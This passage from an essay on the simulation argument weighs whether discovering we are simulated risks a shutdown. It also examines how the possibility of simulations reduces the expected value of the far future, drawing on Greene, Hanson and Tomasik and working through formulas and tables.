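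In his view, the discovery is dangerous because people who learned that they were simulated could change their behaviour, and the run would then stop being a good guide to events in an unsimulated world. According to Futurism, a technology news site, he compares this to a patient in a clinical trial finding out whether they are taking the placebo. Merely speculating about simulations is safer, because people in an unsimulated world would do it too. Turchin and colleagues add that philosophers had discussed the idea for about twenty years without a shutdown. They admit that this is weak evidence, since nobody would be left to notice a shutdown.

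We can put this in the same terms as Margaret's decision. Let a shocking discovery have a value of 1 if the simulation continues, and let shutdown be *K* times as bad. If *s* is the chance of a shocking result, *t* is the chance that it leads to shutdown, and a boring result is worth nothing, the expected value of the experiment is

*s* × [1 − (1 + *K*)*t*]

The experiment is worthwhile only if *t* is below 1/(1 + *K*), whatever the value of *s*. So a physicist cannot defend it just by saying that we are probably not simulated, because a smaller *s* reduces the danger and the hoped-for benefit by the same proportion.

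This changes if the boring result has some value. Suppose that *K* is 1,000, *t* is 1% and *s* is one in a million. A shocking result is then worth about −9, which lowers the expected value of the experiment by 0.000009. A boring result would justify the experiment if it were worth more than about 0.000009, or one part in 110,000 of the value of the discovery. Physicists have other reasons to measure cosmic rays, so a boring result may be worth that much. But if 10<sup>14</sup> future lives would be lost and *K* is 12.5 million, the boring result would have to be worth more than a tenth as much as the discovery.

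Greene (2019) published his warning in the *New York Times* as *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, under a subheading that called the possible findings "either boring or extremely dangerous". Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) points out that simulators could react to a discovery only if they had something monitoring us.

If they did, they might have a better remedy than shutdown. Bostrom suggests that they could edit the memories of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and rerun events without the anomaly. This need not cause the same problem for research as changing people's psychology, because it would bring the simulated history back towards that of an unsimulated world, where the experiment would have found nothing. Shutdown would make more sense if the discovery had already spread, or if starting another run took fewer resources than repairing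 this one.

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, doubt that discovering we are simulated would spoil the research. We would still face wars, pandemics and climate change, and a young person who wanted to be a social worker would have no reason to become a physicist instead. Many people already believe that some agent created the world. Even if society did change, researchers in an unsimulated world might want to know what would happen next, since a faulty experiment could convince people in their own world that they were simulated.

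The simulators might also be simulated. If there are three layers (an unsimulated world, the simulations it runs, and the simulations those run) and we are equally likely to be in either simulated layer, there is a 50% chance that our simulators are in a simulation. If every world above the bottom layer ran a hundred simulations, and we were equally likely to be in any simulated world, the chance would be about 99%. Simulators who suspected this would have a personal interest in how such discoveries turn out, and might shut down worlds that seemed unlikely to make such a discovery.

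Braddon-Mitchell and Latham conclude that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it implies both that we should run the experiment and that we should not. Greene had already replied to a similar objection, that his argument is a version of Pascal's wager. Pascal's wager assumes an infinite reward for belief in God, so even a slight chance of a rival god with the opposite rule would undermine the calculation. Greene replied that the loss from a shutdown is finite, so we can ask which danger is more likely.

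If simulators might end a world either for making the discovery or for failing to make it, the relevant quantity is the difference between the two risks. When *K* is 1,000, a successful experiment is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of shutdown by less than about 0.1 percentage points. Greene's evidence that it would raise the chance by more comes from present research practice, in which a contaminated run is usually worthless. This is some reason to think discovery is more dangerous, but it gives little basis for estimating the difference to a tenth of a percentage point, let alone to one part in 12.5 million, the precision needed if 10<sup>14</sup> future lives are at stake.

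## How much future a simulated world has to lose

In Greene's model, running ancestor simulations looks far more reckless if a shutdown would prevent 10<sup>14</sup> future lives as well as ending eight billion present ones. But only a simulated world can be shut down, and such a world may never have had a large future to lose. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, points out that simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take a computer at least that big. Simulators interested in our century would have little reason to simulate the billions of years after it.

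If the simulators planned to stop the simulation in fifty years anyway, shutting it down today would eliminate 400 billion years of life, assuming a steady population of eight billion. Extinction in an unsimulated world with 10<sup>24</sup> expected future lives of a century each would eliminate 10<sup>26</sup> years, or 250 trillion times as many.

*K* is the ratio of how bad a shutdown would be to how good successful simulations would be. In the earlier example, *K* falls from 12.5 million to 1,000 if a shutdown would end only the lives now under way. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulators would have let history continue for another 10<sup>14</sup> lives raises *K* to about 13,500.

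Life would also go on outside the simulation, which might make a shutdown seem less bad. Greene replies that even if we are not simulated, life would probably go on elsewhere after our extinction. Many cosmologists think that the observable universe contains much other sentient life, and that the whole universe is probably infinite and includes beings just like us.

This is a good answer to someone who is simply comforted by the thought that others will survive. On the total view, however, other life affects either loss only if it takes our place. If humanity died out in an unsimulated world, the galaxies we might have settled could stay empty forever. But simulators who stopped our world would get their computing power back at once, and could use it to run another world just as good. Greene mentions that someone might prefer a shutdown because the end of an unsimulated world would waste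 so much, but he does not reply to the point.

Other life matters more on views where each extra good adds less value than the one before, while suffering keeps its full weight. Saad suggests that being simulated could make a shutdown look better on such a view, because the wider world probably already contains so many good lives that ours would add little, while our suffering would still count. Greene's reply works well here, since our good lives would also add little in an unsimulated universe full of life. Saad also warns against trying to bring about a shutdown too early, even if the future looks bad, because waiting may allow a better way out.

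### Living for today

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Hanson (2001) argues that most simulations are probably short, and few last through all of human history. If we live in one, our world is more likely to end soon than if we were unsimulated. Hanson concludes that, other things being equal, we should care less about our own future and humanity's, and "live more for today". He gives the example of a simulation of a single party, built so that one guest from the future can attend. The other guests have no reason to save for retirement, because the simulation will end that night.

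Few people should give up their pensions over this, because even if you thought there was a 10% chance that the world would stop before you retired, your savings would lose only about a tenth of their expected value. Hanson also doubts that we are simulated. He tells Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that people today spend very little time simulating ordinary farmers or foragers, so our descendants may not be very interested in simulating us.

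In *The simulation argument and human extinction*, an online forum post, Stafforini (2013) applied a similar idea to existential risk. If civilisations like ours nearly always die out early, preventing one catastrophe achieves little, because another will soon follow. If we are simulated, the simulators would probably restart the world soon after we killed ourselves. Extinction is about as bad as classical utilitarians think only if advanced civilisations don't run ancestor simulations. Stafforini concluded that anyone who thinks they might run such simulations should consider extinction "much less serious" than before.

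Aron Vallinder replied on the forum that this makes little practical difference. If we give each possibility a probability of one third, reducing existential risk keeps a third of its value, and a third of 10<sup>24</sup> lives is more than 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Vallinder was also sceptical of arguments that assume much about the simulators' motives, as the claim about restarting does. The simulators might be running many worlds to find out how civilisations survive, in which case our efforts to survive could also help them. Tomasik considers such help a weak reason to work on the far future, partly because one run among many would tell the simulators very little, like a single answer in a survey of 5,000 people.

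### A yearly risk, or a chance that there is a risk

Vallinder's reply treats the chance of shutdown as a single probability covering the whole future. Saad instead describes a tiny, constant chance of shutdown each year, which reduces the expected value of the distant future far more. If the risk is 0.1% a year, a world that would otherwise last a billion years will last only about a thousand on average.

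Now suppose there is a 90% chance that we face no risk of shutdown at all, and a 10% chance that we face a risk of 1% a year. The chance of a shutdown in the first year is again 0.1%. But the expected duration is

0.9 × 1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 900 million years

| Time from now | Chance of survival with a risk of 0.1% a year | Chance of survival with a 10% chance of a risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
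| 1 year | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 years | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 90% |

This comparison was proposed in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum essay which argues that lasting dangers leave humanity an expected 8,200 years. A one-in-*n* chance that the risk exists removes at most one *n*th of the future's value, which is a tenth in the table's example. The commenter mistakenly wrote that it would make the future *n* times less valuable.

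The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar pattern in discounting. When we are unsure of the right discount rate, the lowest plausible one matters most in the long run, because the higher ones soon reduce future value to almost nothing. Christian Gollier showed that a different way of comparing investments gives the opposite result, though most economists now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion. The dispute does not affect the table, since our chance of surviving is the average of the chances under each possible level of risk, weighted by how likely we think each level is.

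If we are simulated, the yearly risk of our world ending might be high. *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that a simulation inside other simulations inherits the dangers of every world above it. If each of ten worlds above ours had a 0.1% chance of ending in a given year, ours would have a chance of about 1%. This assumes time passes at the same speed in all of them. If a thousand of our years took one second of the simulators' time, a war in their world would be very unlikely to interrupt our history.

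An unsimulated world has no risk of shutdown, however high the risk is for simulated ones. So the table's last column seems closer to our situation, and the far future keeps at least the share of its value that corresponds to our chance of being unsimulated. Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, nevertheless called shutdown a good reason not to say that the future is 50 orders of magnitude more important than the present. He thought other risks could fall to about one in a million per century, but that the argument for such safety didn't rule out shutdown. Tomasik gives another reason to doubt the largest figures, which is that our chance of being unsimulated may depend on how large the future is.

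### Why a larger future may not raise the stakes

A larger civilisation can run more simulations of its past. If it does, a larger share of the people who seem to live before space settlement are simulated, so we are less likely to be the unsimulated people on whom the whole future depends.

To take an invented example, suppose that an unsimulated civilisation will have enough resources for *N* future lives, and that it spends a millionth of them on simulated histories like ours. Each history uses the resources of 10<sup>11</sup> lives and ends before anyone settles space. The number of simulated histories is then

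*N* × 10<sup>−6</sup> ÷ 10<sup>11</sup> = *N*/10<sup>17</sup>

When *N* is much larger than 10<sup>17</sup>, our chance of being in the one unsimulated history is about 10<sup>17</sup>/*N*. The expected future at stake is therefore

10<sup>17</sup>/*N* × *N* = 10<sup>17</sup> lives

however large *N* is.

| Future lives if we are unsimulated (*N*) | Simulated histories | Chance that we are unsimulated | Expected future lives at stake |
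|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | almost none | 99.9% | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 | 50% | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 10<sup>58</sup> | 10<sup>41</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>41</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |

This is still more than ten million times the number of people alive today, but it would change some decisions. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on asteroid detection saves 300,000 lives if the expected future holds 10<sup>24</sup> lives. If it holds 10<sup>17</sup>, the same $100 saves about 0.03 lives, roughly as many as it would if spent on bednets. With 10<sup>17</sup> lives at stake, $100 would still save about 20 lives if spent on pandemic preparation and about 100,000 if spent on AI safety.

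Tomasik developed the argument from a reply to Pascal's mugging. If a scenario contains a vast number of people, very few of them can control what happens to all the others, so our chance of being one of those few should shrink as the number of people grows.

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen reaches a related conclusion without appealing to simulations. Suppose that ten billion people live through a time of perils, and that nobody else ever has as much influence over the future. They are among the most influential 10% of people if humanity dies out soon, after 100 billion lives in total, but among the most influential 0.01% if there are 100 trillion lives. Someone who reasons as if they were a random person should therefore consider their own level of influence a thousand times less likely if the future is long. This would reduce 95% confidence in a long future to about 2%. Mogensen thinks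 we can avoid that gloomy conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future. In Tomasik's argument, the likelihood that we are simulated lowers that confidence.

### Deciding for yourself or for all your copies

Tomasik makes the comparison in two ways. One uses the probability that you are somewhere you can affect the far future. If *N* is 10<sup>24</sup> in the invented example, you have about a one-in-ten-million chance of being able to affect 10<sup>24</sup> lives, or 10<sup>17</sup> lives in expectation. You can help the eight billion people around you whether or not you are simulated, as long as any simulation lasts a few decades. The far future therefore has about 12.5 million times as much at stake.

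The other calculation treats your decision as a decision for everyone whose mind works exactly as yours does. You are then choosing for one unsimulated person and ten million simulated ones. If they all work for the far future, only the unsimulated person can achieve anything, and 10<sup>24</sup> lives are at stake. If they all help the people around them, their efforts can reach

10,000,000 × 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives

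The far future again has about 12.5 million times as much at stake. Here the simulations don't change the far future's value, but they make short-term help far more valuable because the same good deed happens in ten million worlds.

Tomasik's own formula allows for other differences between helping now and helping later:

ratio of long-term to short-term value = *T* × *D* ÷ (*E*/*N* + *F*)

*E* is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, and *N* is now the amount in the far future. Both are measured in years of life, adjusted for the complexity of each being's mental life. *F* is the share of far-future experience that belongs to detailed simulations of planets about to settle space. As *N* grows, *E*/*N* becomes negligible but *F* does not, so the ratio stops growing.

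*T* measures how much more it matters to influence a year of future experience than a year of present experience. Tomasik sets it at 10<sup>4</sup> because even if only 0.01% of future experience were 10<sup>8</sup> times as intense as ours, the average intensity would be about 10<sup>4</sup> times ours.

*D* is a discount for the difficulty of helping the far future. Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering, and one of his short-term examples is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. He might be 75% confident that an action will soon reduce wild-animal populations, but only 53% confident that an action will improve the distant future. Subtracting the chance of making things worse leaves 50% and 6%, so he multiplies by about a tenth. He then multiplies by a hundredth because later generations or AI systems may undo our work, which makes *D* 10<sup>−3</sup>.

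For *F*, he supposes that there might be a 0.05% chance that advanced civilisations devote 20% of their experience to ancestor simulations, or 10<sup>−4</sup> in expectation. He assumes that 1% of those simulations cover the period just before space settlement, which makes *F* 10<sup>−6</sup>. The ratio is then

10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ÷ 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup>

so the far future still leads by a factor of ten million. If nobody ever simulated planets like ours, *F* would be zero. Tomasik thinks *E*/*N* may be below 10<sup>−30</sup>, in which case the ratio would be above 10<sup>31</sup>. The simulation argument therefore removes at least 24 zeros and leaves seven.

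| *T* | *D* | *F* | Long-term value ÷ short-term value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> |
| 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−15</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 0.1 |

*Tomasik's estimate is in the first row. The other rows change his inputs.*

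*F* is a share, so it cannot exceed 1. With Tomasik's values for *T* and *D*, far-future work would therefore do more good than short-term help even if every future experience belonged to a simulation of a world like ours. Short-term help does more good only if *T* × *D* is smaller than *F*, for example if future experiences are no more intense than ours and simulations of our period are common. Tomasik accepts that people who want to prevent extinction may not need to discount as much for later generations undoing their work. Dropping that discount completely raises his estimate to 10<sup>9</sup>. He considers it likely but not settled that far-future work does more good, and favours a mixture of short-term work, long-term work and research into the question.

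### If there may be no simulations

The two calculations agree when we know how common simulations are but can differ when we don't. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that nobody simulates people like us and a one-third chance that the invented example is right, with *N* at 10<sup>24</sup>. If we keep those probabilities, we have at least a two-thirds chance of being unsimulated, and the expected future at stake is about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> lives. The cancellation then has almost no effect, as Vallinder's reply suggests.

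If we choose for all our copies, the far future is worth 10<sup>24</sup>. With a one-third chance of ten million simulated copies, the expected reach of short-term help is about 2.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives. The ratio is about 37 million, only three times as high as when simulations were certain. If the chance of simulations were 1%, the ratio would still be only about a hundred times as high as when they were certain. Tomasik therefore thinks his argument needs only a modest probability that the simulation hypothesis is true.

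Thomas's method for estimating the odds that we are simulated gives the same answer. If an unsimulated civilisation has a one-third chance of running ten million histories, it runs 3.3 million on average, so our chance of being unsimulated is about 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Multiplying this by 10<sup>24</sup> lives gives 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, or about 37 million times the present population. Someone who rejects choosing for copies could therefore still accept Tomasik's conclusion, but only if they let the number of simulated people raise their confidence that simulations exist. Otherwise, they can keep nearly the whole astronomical figure.

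The same disagreement arises if simulated minds might have no experiences. If they have none, anyone who has experiences is unsimulated, and short-term help is not multiplied. Saad puts the probability that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible within a century at about 60%, if technological progress continues. If we treat the other 40% as the chance that such minds are impossible, and keep that probability fixed, we are at least 40% likely to be unsimulated and the stakes are astronomical again. If we instead choose for all our copies, the expected number of conscious copies falls by only 40%. The future would also be smaller without digital minds, but Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>35</sup> biological lives is still far above 10<sup>17</sup>.

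Others say that we should act as if we were unsimulated, since only then could we affect so much. Tomasik quotes a remark by Michael Vassar that someone who believes he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right, even though most people with that belief are in mental institutions. But a simulated person can still help the people around them. That help has to be weighed against the small chance of being unsimulated, which still counts for more in the invented example.

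The long term might not take priority for someone who ignores very small probabilities. If *N* is 10<sup>58</sup>, the chance of being unsimulated is one in 10<sup>41</sup>, and a person who treated that as zero would care only about the short term. Choosing for all your copies avoids this problem, because one of them is certainly unsimulated, however many there are.

### Long, small and rare simulations

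Some simulations might last long enough to have large futures of their own, but these add little to the stakes if there are also many short simulations. In the invented example with 10<sup>24</sup> lives, suppose half of the simulation budget goes to one long run, with room for 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> lives, and the rest to five million short histories. We have about a one-in-five-million chance of being in the long run, so it adds 10<sup>11</sup> expected lives to the 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> at stake from the chance that we are unsimulated. If the whole budget went to one long run instead, we would have an even chance of being unsimulated, and 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> expected lives would be at stake.

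The argument therefore holds only if short runs are much more common than long ones. Tomasik expects this because most computer programs and companies are short-lived, and because errors would build up in a long simulation until it no longer resembled real history. Long simulations might also contain short ones, since their inhabitants could run simulations too.

If almost no civilisation survives long enough to run simulations, there are few simulated people, but our own future is probably short too. Civilisations might instead survive but lose interest in simulations. Tomasik replies that a few would probably value ancestor simulations for their own sake, and guesses that this keeps *F* above 10<sup>−15</sup> or 10<sup>−20</sup>. With *F* at 10<sup>−20</sup>, the far future matters more by a factor of 10<sup>21</sup>.

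The cancellation fails completely if the number of simulations does not grow with the size of the future. Historians might need a million runs to understand our period and have no use for more, however powerful their computers became. Our chance of being unsimulated would then be about one in a million for any *N*. With 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, the expected number of lives at stake would be 10<sup>18</sup>, and with 10<sup>58</sup> it would be 10<sup>52</sup>.

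Many simulations might also be so small that short-term help would reach few people. The computing power needed to simulate everyone on Earth could instead run billions of simulations of one person. Hanson notes that someone in a small simulation might have less reason to help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would not include Ethiopia. Tomasik leaves such simulations out of *F* and doubts that they are common enough to matter much, since it may be hard to fake convincing friends and strangers without simulating them.

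Finally, the multiplied value of short-term help depends on whether copies count. Tomasik thinks they do, and that ten million simulated children recovering from malaria in exactly the same way is much better than one recovering. He cites Bostrom's point that an infinite universe probably already contains every possible human experience. If duplicates added nothing, preventing pain in such a universe would be pointless, because the same pain would exist somewhere else anyway.
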